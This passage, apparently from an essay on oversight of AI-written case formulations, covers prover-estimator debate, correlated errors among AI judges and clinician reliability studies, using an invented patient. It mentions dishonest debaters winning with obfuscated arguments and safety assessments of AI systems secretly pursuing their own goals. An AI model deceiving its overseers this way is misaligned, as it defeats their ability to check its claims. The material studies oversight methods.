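From claim 4 onwards, the formulation is mostly a chain. Suppose a checker accepts claims 1 to 3 as reports and gives claim 4 a probability of 0.8. Claim 5, the rule for living, gets 0.8 if claim 4 is true. Claim 6, the father's role, gets 0.6 if claims 4 and 5 are true, and claim 7, the effect of the December scene, gets 0.7 if claims 4 to 6 are true. Claim 8, that checking and avoidance keep the belief alive, gets 0.9 if claim 4 is true. The product of these five probabilities is about 0.24, even though none of them is low.

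The therapist may not need the whole chain. A plan for Irene to release a payroll run after a single check rests mainly on claims 4 and 8. On the same figures, the probability that both are true is 0.72. The claims about the father add nothing to the case for the plan. An overseer deciding whether to rely on a formulation should therefore ask which claims the decision depends on. Adding the childhood memories may make the account more satisfying, but the longer account cannot be more probable than the shorter one it contains.

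### A debate about probabilities

This arithmetic is useful only if somebody supplies honest probabilities. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody could locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025, and revised it in July 2026, so that the critic would no longer have to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument, and another, the estimator, estimates how probable its parts are.

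1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator states a probability for the claim at issue.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's figure for the original claim was too high, too low or about right, and chooses one subclaim to pursue.
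5. The two repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover gains when the estimator's figures for the subclaims are inconsistent with its figure for the claim above them, but only if the prover named the direction of the error. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the subclaims. The game is zero-sum and the stakes rise each round, so an estimator that misreports early and is caught late ends up worse off.

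Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover pursues will almost certainly be true, so the estimator's figure is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator can still consistently rate the main claim false, because one of the 100 subclaims is certain to be false. The same approach would help the senior colleague who thinks Irene's workload explains her trouble but cannot say which of the therapist's claims is wrong. The colleague could give moderate probabilities to several of the claims, and the therapist would have to show that a particular probability was wrong.

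An estimator could use the same freedom to defeat an honest prover by taking a little off every subclaim. The protocol therefore protects honest provers only if their arguments are stable. In the revised version, a decomposition is stable to degree ρ (the Greek letter rho) if it satisfies this condition:

if the probability of every subclaim is wrong by at most ε, the probability of the main claim is wrong by at most ρ × ε

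The condition must hold even if the errors combine in the most damaging way. An argument might need ten subclaims, all of them true, to which an estimator gives a probability of 98% each. In the worst case, no two failures overlap, so the ten 2% chances of failure add up to 20% and ρ is 10. If any six of the ten were enough, the argument would fail only when at least five subclaims failed together. The estimator's doubts could then lower the probability of the main claim by at most 4 percentage points, so ρ is 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to a common precaution in reviews of scientific studies, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the overall result depends on it.

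They prove two results, in which d is the number of levels of subclaims.

- **Completeness:** if the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and the decomposition is stable, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power the estimator has.
- **Soundness:** for any prover there is an estimator, using moderately more computation, that limits the prover's average earnings to roughly the share of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1).

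A prover that lies more often therefore has a lower expected reward. Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument gives a dishonest prover no advantage. Both results concern average rewards and do not guarantee that a judge will identify the honest side in every debate.

With two levels of subclaims, an honest prover can count on a reward of 1/8 if ρ is 2, but only 1/1,000 if ρ is 10. Rewards that small would be hard to learn from. The paper's analysis implies that when every subclaim is needed, the protocol has no real advantage over a critic who attacks subclaims at random. The protocol will therefore reject some correct arguments from honest provers, because every way of splitting those arguments into subclaims is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell such an argument from a false one of the same form. However, the prover needs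 only one stable way of splitting the argument, and may choose which to present.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version, and became co-authors. The original definition of stability limited errors in conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given how the earlier ones turned out. The new one limits errors in marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim by itself. Suppose there are three subclaims, any two are enough to establish the main claim, and the estimator gives each 90%. If each must have a 90% chance however the others turn out, the main claim is about 97% likely. If only the marginal probabilities are fixed, the estimator's probabilities may have the subclaims fail in pairs, which lowers the main claim's probability to 85%. The corrected definition therefore allows for subclaims that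 fail together, which makes converging evidence weaker than it looks.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain account of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) suggest that if enough independent evidence supports each judgement a person has to make, a prover can build a stable argument by something like a majority vote over the evidence. They leave open whether a human judge who is given three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces are independent.

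In the comments on that account, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had never doubted that a protocol could stay safe by ignoring every suspicious argument. She thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol does not do this for the examples she and Christiano had described. Irving agreed. He also conceded, in reply to other readers, that the protocol needs an estimator with all the prover's knowledge, and that a systematic bias in the human judges can undermine it. For example, if judges are too ready to blame parents, a debate that ends with their verdict on Irene's father will reward blaming him too readily.

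The only reported attempt to train AI systems in this way did not get far enough to test the theory. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and multiple-choice questions about long passages, with a stronger AI model judging the final subclaims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate from a larger model, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had the passage. The provers hardly changed during training, and their subclaims often drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards and what this kind of training can teach, and say that the failure is not just a matter of scale. However, the models were too weak and the debates too shallow to show whether the mismatch or the small scale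 was responsible.

### Correct pieces and a wrong total

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use the example of ten papers that share one unproven assumption as part of a wider argument about the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. They class this assessment as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, the kind on which people make systematic errors. It is difficult because researchers cannot measure the property they care about and have to judge how relevant their substitutes for it are, and because the findings are correlated.

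They trace the correlations to three sources. AI systems that share training data and internal weights tend to make the same errors, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to notice, such as two papers that use the same technique, but someone who compared the findings two at a time would miss others. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Reading only a few key papers makes the correlations simpler, but then the overseer has to trust whoever chose the papers.

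Experiments with AI judges show how large the effect can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged 1,000 items with known answers. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item should have fooled all nine, but 51 did. About half of these shared mistakes came from judges wrongly answering "contradiction". The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

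effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than three.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note by a newcomer to the field, applies similar reasoning to the majority vote in the first version of prover-estimator debate. Suppose each piece of evidence is misleading 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of many pieces is almost never wrong. If they all come from one shared blind spot, the majority is wrong 5% of the time however many pieces there are. A judge who tests the pieces one at a time finds the same 5% error rate in both cases. The note suggests estimating the correlation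 from a prover's past debates, though it acknowledges that a patient adversary could first build up a clean record. The calculation is correct and can be checked by hand.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train AI systems for such tasks and find an unsolved problem in each. One is generalisation, in which developers train a system on a related task that they can score and hope that the skill transfers. For example, they might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then design better ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has transferred without judging the harder task, and judging that task was the original difficulty. The same would be true of a system trained to predict patients' symptoms, which could correctly predict that Irene will sleep badly next week and still be wrong about her father.

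The other way is scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing protocols combine the pieces too simply. The original form of debate, for example, treats an argument as a deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. But in a safety assessment each piece yields only a probability, and the overseer needs to know how the probabilities are related before combining them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily. They propose testing AI systems on sets of correlated events, and testing new protocols on tasks that experts can judge but the overseers cannot.

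Direct replies to their argument are hard to find. The closest is the revision of prover-estimator debate from two months later, which shares an author, Geoffrey Irving. The revised protocol does more than multiply independent probabilities, because its estimator can express correlations between subclaims and its definition of stability allows for errors that coincide. But it deals with correlated evidence largely by rejecting arguments that are too sensitive to it. If a prover wants to show that an argument is robust because many separate findings support it, someone still has to judge whether those findings are separate.

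### Evidence from one person's account

Neither paper discusses case formulation, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. The problem of correlated evidence readily applies here, because almost everything the therapist knows about Irene comes from Irene. If a checker removes any one of the three observations behind claim 4, the other two still support it, but removing Irene's account removes all three. Testing the claim by dropping one observation at a time would therefore make it look robust, while dropping one source at a time would show that it depends entirely on her account.

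Other sources would mostly strengthen claims 1 to 3, which need support least. The payroll software may keep a log of how often Irene opens each run, her manager could describe the scene in December, and her sister could say whether their father really read the school reports aloud at dinner. None of these sources would directly show what Irene believes about herself or what she concluded from those dinners.

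The therapist is a second shared source. A therapist who suspects a core belief will ask about childhood and may not ask how the work was divided after the other clerk left. The notes will then contain plenty of evidence for the belief and little for other explanations, so a checker who compares each claim with the notes will find good support for the belief. A second checker with the same training adds little if both accept the story because of a shared stereotype. The same applies when one AI model writes a formulation and a similar model checks it.

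Part of the safety argument applies less well here. Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried because a wrong safety assessment could lead to disaster before anyone discovers the mistake. Science has usually had time to correct its errors. Physicists, for example, believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiment and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Irene's therapist also has time, and can revise the formulation when they meet next week. But Bowkis and colleagues name psychology as a field where this kind of correction works less well, because its hypotheses are hard to verify. Weekly sessions will show whether Irene is sleeping and whether she is checking less, but they will provide much less information about whether her father caused the belief.

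A formulation is also far smaller than a safety assessment that draws on hundreds of studies, so a checker could diagram it on one page, writing the source beside each of Irene's claims and drawing lines between those that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues mention a formal version, the Bayesian belief network, which records how uncertain claims depend on each other and calculates the effect on the conclusion. The diagram would stop the checker from counting Irene's account three times, but it would not supply the missing probabilities, such as how often people who remember a harsh father and check their work repeatedly have no such belief.

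Stability is a harder standard for a formulation to meet. Claims 4 to 8 must all be true for the whole formulation to be true, and they don't each have several independent lines of evidence. Prover-estimator debate would therefore probably reject Irene's formulation even if it were entirely true. It is more likely to accept the narrower claim that repeated checking keeps her anxious, because she could test this on many different days by releasing runs after a single check. Even those results would partly depend on her own reports of how anxious she felt.

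## Agreement among clinicians, part by part

A checker who gives claim 4 a probability of 0.8 helps an overseer only if other competent checkers would give it a similar figure. The closest human test is to have several clinicians assess the same patient independently, then compare their conclusions about each part of the case. Researchers have done this with psychoanalysts, cognitive therapists and behaviour therapists, and how much the clinicians agree depends heavily on which part is compared.

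### The consensus problem

Philip Seitz worked at the Institute for Psychoanalysis in Chicago. In a chapter of Gottschalk and Auerbach's *Methods of Research in Psychotherapy* (1966), he described how six psychoanalysts tried to identify each patient's "focal conflict", the conflict that mattered most, and agreed on few cases in three years. Spencer notes that Seitz blamed both their unchecked intuitions and their attention to different aspects of the same patient. Seitz thought that "each of us tends to be only partly right".

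He asked for more systematic methods, and psychodynamic researchers later produced several, beginning with Lester Luborsky's core conflictual relationship theme in 1977. But his own result does not show how far the disagreement extended, because analysts who cannot agree on a central conflict might still agree about what the patient complained of. To find out, researchers had to score the parts of a formulation separately.

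### Problems and beliefs

Persons, Mooney and Padesky studied agreement among 46 clinicians in 1995, most of whom had some training in cognitive therapy. According to Flinn and colleagues, the clinicians worked from recordings or transcripts of interviews with two depressed and anxious clients. Each clinician listed up to six problems per client. They then went through a prepared list of underlying beliefs and attitudes and scored each one from 0 to 10 for relevance to the client.

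Agreement on individual problems ranged from 13% to 97.8% for one client and from 67.4% to 100% for the other. For the beliefs, the ICC for a single clinician ranged from 0.07 to 0.70 and averaged 0.46. The lowest figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because an ICC falls when the things rated differ little from one another. If most of the attitudes on the list suited a client about equally well, the ICC could be near zero even when clinicians gave similar scores.

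Persons and Bertagnolli (1999), in *Inter-rater reliability of cognitive-behavioral case formulations of depression*, repeated the exercise with 47 clinicians and three depressed women whom Persons had interviewed in her private practice. The clinicians identified 67% of the women's overt problems. The average ICC for a single clinician was 0.37 for ratings of the women's beliefs. Persons and Bertagnolli suspected that the rating task was too vague, since a belief may be active at work but not at home, so they sometimes gave the clinicians a specific context, but this did not improve agreement.

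Suppose two therapists each score two beliefs for the same client, "I am incompetent" and "Other people are hostile". If the ICC is 0.37 and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the therapists will put the two beliefs in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These two studies are closer to an overseer's situation than most of this literature, because the clinicians did not have to think of the beliefs themselves. They judged how well someone else's list fitted an interview they had all studied, much as a checker would judge claim 4 against the notes on Irene. In a similar task, Mumma and Smith (2001) asked ten raters to score prepared descriptions of how four women thought, felt and behaved in particular situations. Flinn and colleagues give the single-rater ICCs as 0.33 to 0.63. Recognising a well-supported belief may still be easier than thinking of one,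 but the single-judge figures do not suggest that clinicians find it easy.

### Comparison with an expert

Kuyken, Fothergill and colleagues (2005), in *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation*, compared clinicians' formulations with a benchmark. They gave the same case to 115 mental health practitioners at training workshops and asked them to fill in a diagram designed by the cognitive therapist Judith Beck. Beck's own completed diagram was the benchmark.

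The practitioners mostly agreed with Beck, and with one another, about the descriptive parts, but agreement fell as the parts required more inference. According to Spencer, it was high for the client's presenting problems, moderate for compensatory strategies (what a person does to cope with a belief) and poor for dysfunctional assumptions. Across all components, it ranged from 73% to 7%. Irene's repeated checking would count as a compensatory strategy, and claim 5, her rule about never making a mistake, is the kind of assumption on which agreement was poor.

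Kuyken and colleagues also rated the quality of each formulation and judged only 44% to be at least good enough. An overseer who compared an AI system's formulation with a typical practitioner's would therefore often be using a poor standard.

In *Rate of Agreement Between Clinicians on the Content of a Cognitive Formulation*, Dudley, Park and colleagues (2010) found the same pattern in a more difficult kind of case. They showed 82 clinicians a video of a psychologist playing a person with delusional beliefs, and compared the clinicians' formulations with one written by three experts. Agreement was good for overt behaviour, emotions and some aspects of early experience, but poorer for core beliefs and assumptions.

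Researchers often treat 70% agreement as the minimum for good reliability. Flinn and colleagues calculate that fewer than a third of the items in these two studies reached it, and the result was similar when they counted only accredited clinicians. However, low agreement with a benchmark doesn't show that practitioners would reject it. A practitioner who wrote down a different rule for living from Beck's might have accepted hers if shown it. Because the 7% figure describes what practitioners wrote, it is weaker evidence about checkers than the belief ratings that Persons and her colleagues collected.

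Psychodynamic formulations of the same patient also agree less on the explanatory mechanism than on predisposing life events. Sørbye and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the similarity of paired formulations from 1 to 7, where some pairs were about the same patient and others about different patients. Pairs about the same patient averaged 4.8 for life events and 3.9 for the mechanism. Pairs about different patients averaged 2.0 and 1.7, so the writers had captured something particular to each patient even in the mechanism.

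The raters in that study agreed much more than the writers did. For whole formulations, the ICC for a single rater's similarity scores was 0.82. But the raters only had to decide whether two texts gave the same account, and half of the pairs were about different people, which made large differences easy to see. They might still have disagreed about which account was right.

Of the measures in these studies, Sørbye and colleagues' mechanism ratings are also the closest to the integrative claims about Irene. The cognitive studies mainly score what clinicians put in each box of a diagram, such as a belief or a behaviour. They provide little evidence on whether two clinicians would agree about the arrows between boxes, for instance that a father's reactions led to a belief.

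### Training and experience

Kuyken and colleagues found that practitioners with more clinical experience and formal accreditation wrote better formulations and agreed more. Practitioners who had not yet qualified were the most likely to miss an important part of the benchmark. But Flinn and colleagues point out that the unqualified group did better than accredited practitioners on some inferential items, including the core belief "I'm unlovable", so inexperience may not fully explain the low agreement.

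In Dudley and colleagues' study, clinicians with more general experience agreed more with the experts overall, and those with more experience of cognitive therapy agreed more on the theory-driven parts. But clinicians with more experience of working with people with psychosis agreed less with the experts. Dudley and colleagues suggest that this specialist knowledge may hinder formulation. The specialists may instead have noticed something the experts missed. Comparison with a benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it counts every departure as an error.

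Persons and Bertagnolli found that therapists with a PhD were more accurate at identifying overt problems. However, Spencer notes that no measure of training or clinical experience predicted how well clinicians agreed with each other on the belief ratings. She also describes a psychodynamic study in which clinicians with no experience of that therapy agreed slightly better (ICC 0.91) than experienced ones (0.79).

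Flinn and colleagues conclude that training probably improves agreement, partly because one study with training found higher agreement than another without it. Those studies also differed in their patients, methods and theory, so the comparison is weak. The clinicians in both of Persons's studies received training as part of the research, and their single-judge agreement on beliefs was still poor. In a 2007 comparison by Kendjelic and Eells, which Spencer reviews, trained clinicians were more likely than an untrained group to propose a mechanism behind a client's difficulties, but this doesn't show that training made them more likely to propose the same mechanism.

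### Where the pattern breaks down

In 1983 Wilson and Evans found low agreement even on overt problems. They gave 118 clinicians, all with doctorates, written descriptions of three fictional children and asked them to select which behaviours to treat. One group read about children with three problems each and the other about children with six. Flinn and colleagues report agreement of 38% to 42% for the three-problem cases and 30% to 43% for the six-problem cases. The similarity of the clinicians' rankings of the problems ranged from 0.13 to 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings.

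The problems in this task were there on the page, so clinicians did not have to guess at a hidden belief. The difficult part was probably choosing among the problems. Clinicians may agree that a child has tantrums, wets the bed and avoids school but disagree about which problem to treat first, because that depends on which they think is most serious or is causing the others. Similarly, every checker might accept claims 1 to 3 about Irene, yet one might consider her sleep the main problem while another is more concerned about her isolation at work. Checkers still have to make this judgement when a synthesis is broken into descriptive claims, and it also affects the unlisted claim that the eight claims are the main explanation of her difficulties.

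There are exceptions in the other direction too. In 1994, Muran, Segal and Samstag reported average ICCs of 0.90 or more for scenarios describing how eight clients behaved, felt and thought. Agreement was as high for the thoughts as for the behaviour. But the researchers had mixed the real scenarios with less relevant and irrelevant ones, and Flinn and colleagues suspect that such alternatives can be straw men that raters easily dismiss. Someone testing checkers of AI-written narratives could make the same mistake. If the planted false claims are absurd, the checkers will agree almost perfectly, and the test will reveal little about how they would handle a plausible one.

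Persons, Mooney and Padesky described agreement as moderate on overt problems and high on beliefs, except for one type of belief in one client. This appears to reverse the usual pattern because the high figures were for groups of five clinicians.

### What pooling does

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain in reliability from pooling, or averaging, several judges' ratings. If r is the reliability of one judge and k is the number of judges, then:

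pooled reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the lowest ICC in the 1995 study, r is 0.07 and k is 5:

5 × 0.07 / (1 + 4 × 0.07) = 0.35 / 1.28 ≈ 0.27

The highest single-judge ICC, 0.70, becomes 0.92 when ratings are pooled. Flinn and colleagues list both single-judge and pooled ICCs for three of the studies, and the formula reproduces the pooled figures almost exactly.

| Study | One judge | Judges pooled | Formula gives | Reported |
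|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, Mooney and Padesky, lowest | 0.07 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Persons, Mooney and Padesky, highest | 0.70 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Persons and Bertagnolli, lowest | 0.13 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Persons and Bertagnolli, highest | 0.66 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mumma and Smith, lowest | 0.33 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mumma and Smith, highest | 0.63 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

This match is not a discovery about clinicians. The usual way of calculating a pooled ICC is algebraically equivalent to applying the formula to the single-judge ICC, so the pooled figures contain no extra evidence of agreement. The "poor" 0.37 and the "good" 0.72 that Persons and Bertagnolli report for their belief ratings describe the same clinicians and the same scores. (Applying the formula to 0.37 gives 0.75. The reported average is slightly lower because averaging several pooled ICCs is not the same as pooling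 the average ICC.)

The pooled figure estimates how closely the average score from one group of five clinicians would match the average from another group of five. It would be the right figure for a clinic that always used a panel of five, but not for an overseer with one checker.

The formula also gives the number of checkers an overseer would need to reach a pooled reliability of 0.80. With a single-judge ICC of 0.46, the average in the 1995 study, the overseer would need five. An ICC of 0.37 requires seven checkers, 0.07 requires 54, and 0.70 requires two. An overseer could therefore assign one person to compare the descriptive claims with the notes and a panel to rate the beliefs. This would be expensive for a long narrative with dozens of inferential claims. AI checkers would be cheaper, but the formula assumes that judges' errors are independent, and AI models often make the same errors.

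### Two reviews with opposite rankings

Flinn and colleagues searched the literature in April 2014 and found 18 studies, covering 152 clients and about 550 clinicians and raters. All but three of the studies came from the United States. Reliability ranged from virtually none to substantial. Flinn and colleagues thought psychodynamic formulations somewhat more reliable than cognitive or behavioural ones, which is surprising, since psychodynamic therapists make some of the deepest inferences.

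Spencer updated the search a decade later and reviewed 32 studies. She kept 15 of the original 18 and added 17, some of them older studies that the first review had missed. She left out Wilson and Evans because their cases were children, which removed the clearest evidence of low agreement on overt problems. Spencer ranks formulations without a particular theory, such as those based on the four Ps (a shorter version of the five Ps), as the most reliable, followed by those that combine theories, then cognitive ones, then psychodynamic ones.

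The reviews also differ on details. Flinn and colleagues report that agreement in the study by Dudley and colleagues ranged from 8.9% to 95%, while Spencer reports 32% to 92%. Spencer found several such discrepancies and attributes them to unclear reporting in the original papers. Researchers use words like "rater" and "judge" sometimes for the people who write formulations and sometimes for those who compare them.

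Neither ranking is a good guide to which theory produces more agreement. Flinn and colleagues warn that the psychodynamic studies often pooled several judges' scores or had clinicians choose from standard categories, both of which can raise the figures. Reliability fell when they looked at single judges in studies that combined cognitive and psychoanalytic ideas. In one such study from 1986, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.88 for the average judge and from 0.39 to 0.97 for the pooled judges. The single-judge range is about as wide as the one for cognitive therapists in 1995.

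Spencer ranks formulations without a theory first for agreement, based on three studies that measured different things. In one, clinicians' formulations agreed with an expert benchmark 22% of the time. In another, agreement was 60.5%, which she considers below the acceptable level. The high figures come from the third, in which raters coded the ideas in formulations that other people had written. Two coders may agree that a formulation contains a core belief without judging whether the patient holds it. Spencer suggests that broad, simple categories are easier to agree on, which is plausible, but a broad category can also hide a disagreement. Two therapists could both enter "childhood" under predisposing factors for Irene when one means her father's silences and the other means rivalry with her sister.

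Spencer acknowledges these difficulties and concludes that formulation is neither totally reliable nor totally unreliable. Both reviews agree that clinicians are more consistent about descriptive parts than inferential ones. That conclusion is better supported than either ranking, because several studies found the difference among the same clinicians working on the same cases, whereas the rankings compare studies that differ in almost every way. To compare theories fairly, researchers would need to give the same cases to clinicians from each school and report single-judge agreement for every part.

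### Agreement about quality

More recent studies have measured whether judges agree on how good a formulation is. *Inter‐rater reliability of the Team Formulation Quality Rating Scale (TFQS)* examines meetings in which hospital staff discuss a patient and build a formulation together. Researchers scored 46 of these meetings on the scale's items. Agreement on the total score was excellent, with an ICC of 0.926. The ICCs for the scale's two sections were 0.66 and 0.73, and kappa for individual items ranged from 0.212 to 0.838.

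Kappas and ICCs are not directly comparable, but adding up items improves reliability in much the same way as adding judges, because errors on separate items partly cancel. Two checkers can therefore give a formulation nearly the same overall mark while disagreeing about which of its parts are sound. An overseer who wants to use step-by-step checking to reject claim 6 and keep claim 8 needs checkers to agree on each claim, and high agreement on the total does not guarantee that.

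In *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors*, clinical supervisors scored formulations on four qualities. They agreed most about coherence, meaning whether the parts of an account fit together, and least about whether the account was specific to the client. The typical gap between supervisors' scores was 0.83 for coherence, 1.09 for comprehensiveness, 1.12 for complexity and 1.44 for specificity. The gap for coherence may be small partly because the formulations differed little in coherence. Still, the order fits the worry that people can easily approve a story because it is fluent.

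### Shared stereotypes and partial truths

Clinicians can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. Caston and Martin demonstrated this in 1993 with eight psychoanalysts. Four of them read transcripts of a patient's first five hours of analysis and rated the patient in five areas of psychoanalytic interest, including wishes. The other four rated the same areas without reading the transcripts. Flinn and colleagues report the rank correlations, which measure how similarly two people order a set of items (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation). The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 among the analysts who had read the transcripts. They still ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 between analysts who had read them and those who had not, and from 0.31 to 0.87 for the patient's wishes.

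Some of the analysts' agreement must therefore have come from a shared idea of what patients are like. Caston and Martin called the result a "mannequin" formulation that would suit almost anybody. Reading the transcripts did improve agreement, so the ratings were not based only on stereotypes. But an ordinary reliability study has no group without the transcripts, so researchers would have attributed all of the agreement to the evidence.

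An overseer could use this design to test checkers of an AI-written narrative. One group would receive the narrative and the notes, and another would receive only the narrative. If both groups gave claim 4 about 0.8, the checkers with the notes might still be right, but they would probably be relying more on their beliefs about anxious payroll clerks in general than on what Irene told the clinician. On claims 1 to 3, checkers without the notes could only guess, so a large difference between the groups would suggest that the checkers who had the notes were using them.

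Disagreement can be equally misleading, as Seitz's remark about being partly right implies. Suppose one therapist rates the importance of Irene's belief in her own incompetence at 9 out of 10 and her workload at 2, while another rates the belief at 2 and the workload at 9. An ICC would treat the difference as error. Pooling the scores would give both explanations 5.5, which neither therapist would defend. But both therapists could be partly right if the extra work caused the mistake in December and the belief made the mistake unbearable. The overseer would learn more by asking each therapist what the other had missed, which separate ratings do not show.

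## Methods designed to make formulations reproducible

After Seitz's study, psychodynamic researchers developed methods that break formulation into smaller tasks with written rules. They had proposed more than fifteen by 1993, according to a count that Spencer cites. These methods are the closest thing to a practical trial of decomposition on explanations of real people, though nobody designed them for overseeing AI. In most of them, each judge does one narrow task, and either a rule or a team combines the results.

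### Counting wishes and responses

Luborsky's method, the first of these, is used to identify a patient's core conflictual relationship theme: what the person tends to want from others, how others respond, and how the person reacts. Crits-Christoph and colleagues tested it on 35 patients in 1988. Spencer's account of the procedure can be set out in four steps.

1. Two judges read transcripts of early therapy sessions and pick out at least ten relationship episodes, which are short stories about dealings with another person. They rate how complete each story is and drop the sketchiest.
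2. Two experienced clinicians separately read the remaining episodes. In each one they note the patient's wish, the other person's response and the patient's own response.
3. Each clinician joins the most frequent wish and responses into a theme.
4. Research assistants translate both themes into a standard list of categories, so that differences in wording do not count as disagreement.

Suppose Irene's early sessions contain ten episodes: three about her father, three about colleagues, two about her manager and two about her sister. In one, from November, she asks a colleague how the new software handles overtime. He sighs and says it was in the training, and she stays late to work it out alone. The first clinician notes a wish to be thought capable, a belittling response from the colleague, and a retreat into working alone. The clinician finds similar wishes and responses in six other episodes,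 so writes that Irene wants people to think she is capable, that they belittle her, and that she hides and copes alone.

The second clinician notes the same two responses but thinks Irene simply wanted help. The resulting theme is that Irene wants support, people belittle her, and she copes alone. The colleague's response is in the transcript, but the clinicians have to infer Irene's wish.

In published studies, too, agreement on wishes is lowest or tied for lowest of the three. Popp and colleagues (1996) applied the method to the dreams and waking stories of 13 clients. Hegarty and colleagues (2020) used a revised category list with 20 patients who had both depression and personality disorders. Tallberg and colleagues (2020) had pairs of experienced clinicians score recorded interviews with 52 patients. The kappas below come from Spencer and from Flinn and colleagues.

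| Study | Wish | Response of others | Response of self | Type of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph, 1988 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.61 | Weighted |
| Popp, 1996 (waking stories) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Weighted |
| Hegarty, 2020 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | Unweighted |
| Tallberg, 2020 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 | Unweighted |

The later figures are lower partly because they use a different statistic. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and, according to Tallberg and colleagues, usually comes out higher. Crits-Christoph and colleagues also trained their judges in the method, while the judges in the two 2020 studies received no training.

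Giving judges a fixed list of categories has not reliably made agreement easier. Spencer identifies six studies that used such a list, and their results range from poor to excellent. Flinn and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a smaller set. A list removes differences in wording, but Irene's two clinicians still have to choose between "to be thought capable" and "to get help" if those are separate entries.

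The method finds patterns that recur. In 1995, Barber and colleagues had one team derive themes from depressed patients' pre-treatment interviews and another team derive them from the same patients' early therapy sessions. The weighted kappas between the two sets of themes ranged from 0.40 to 1.0.

However, the rules also limit what the theme can explain. They cover only encounters with other people, so nobody will record that Irene's firm failed to replace a clerk, which is the rival explanation a checker would most need to consider. Counting episodes can show that Irene reacts to her manager as she once did to her father, but it cannot show that her father's behaviour caused the reaction, so the theme also leaves out claim 6.

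### Rating candidate statements

A research group at Mount Zion Hospital in San Francisco developed the plan formulation method. They believed that patients hold harmful beliefs from childhood and test those beliefs on the therapist. A plan has four parts: the patient's goals, the obstructions (mainly the harmful beliefs), the tests the patient is likely to set, and the insights that would help. For Irene, one goal might be to ask for help without shame. An obstruction might be her belief that people turn cold when they see her mistakes. She might test that belief by admitting a mistake and watching the therapist's reaction.

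Rosenberg and colleagues tried the method on five patients in 1986. A team of clinicians read transcripts of the intake interview and the first two hours of therapy, and wrote a plan together. They then reduced each part of the plan to between 15 and 30 short statements and mixed in a similar number of alternatives, some plausible but less relevant and some irrelevant. Other judges read the same transcripts and independently rated every statement from 0 to 8 for relevance. They did not have to write an explanation or decide how the statements fitted together.

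Curtis and colleagues repeated the exercise on one case in 1988. Flinn and colleagues give the ICCs for the average rating of the four or five independent judges as 0.90 for goals, 0.93 for obstructions, 0.84 for insights and 0.72 for tests. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives a single judge's reliability as roughly 0.64 to 0.69 for goals but only 0.34 to 0.39 for tests. The lower figure for tests is unsurprising, because a judge rating them has to predict what the patient will do to the therapist and why. *The Plan Formulation Method*, a later description of the procedure, calls its reliability "excellent", which is fair for the average of a panel but not for one judge rating tests.

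The irrelevant statements also raise the figures. Suppose judges disagree a good deal about the statements the team actually wrote, so that real differences between statements contribute 1 unit of variation to the scores and disagreement contributes 2:

ICC = 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33

Now add an equal number of decoys that everyone rates about 5 points lower. Every group average is then 2.5 points from the overall average, which adds 2.5² = 6.25 units of variation between statements:

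ICC = (1 + 6.25) / (1 + 6.25 + 2) = 0.78

The judges have shown only that they can reject a statement like "Irene resents her children" when the client never mentioned children. They are no better than before at telling which of the team's statements are right.

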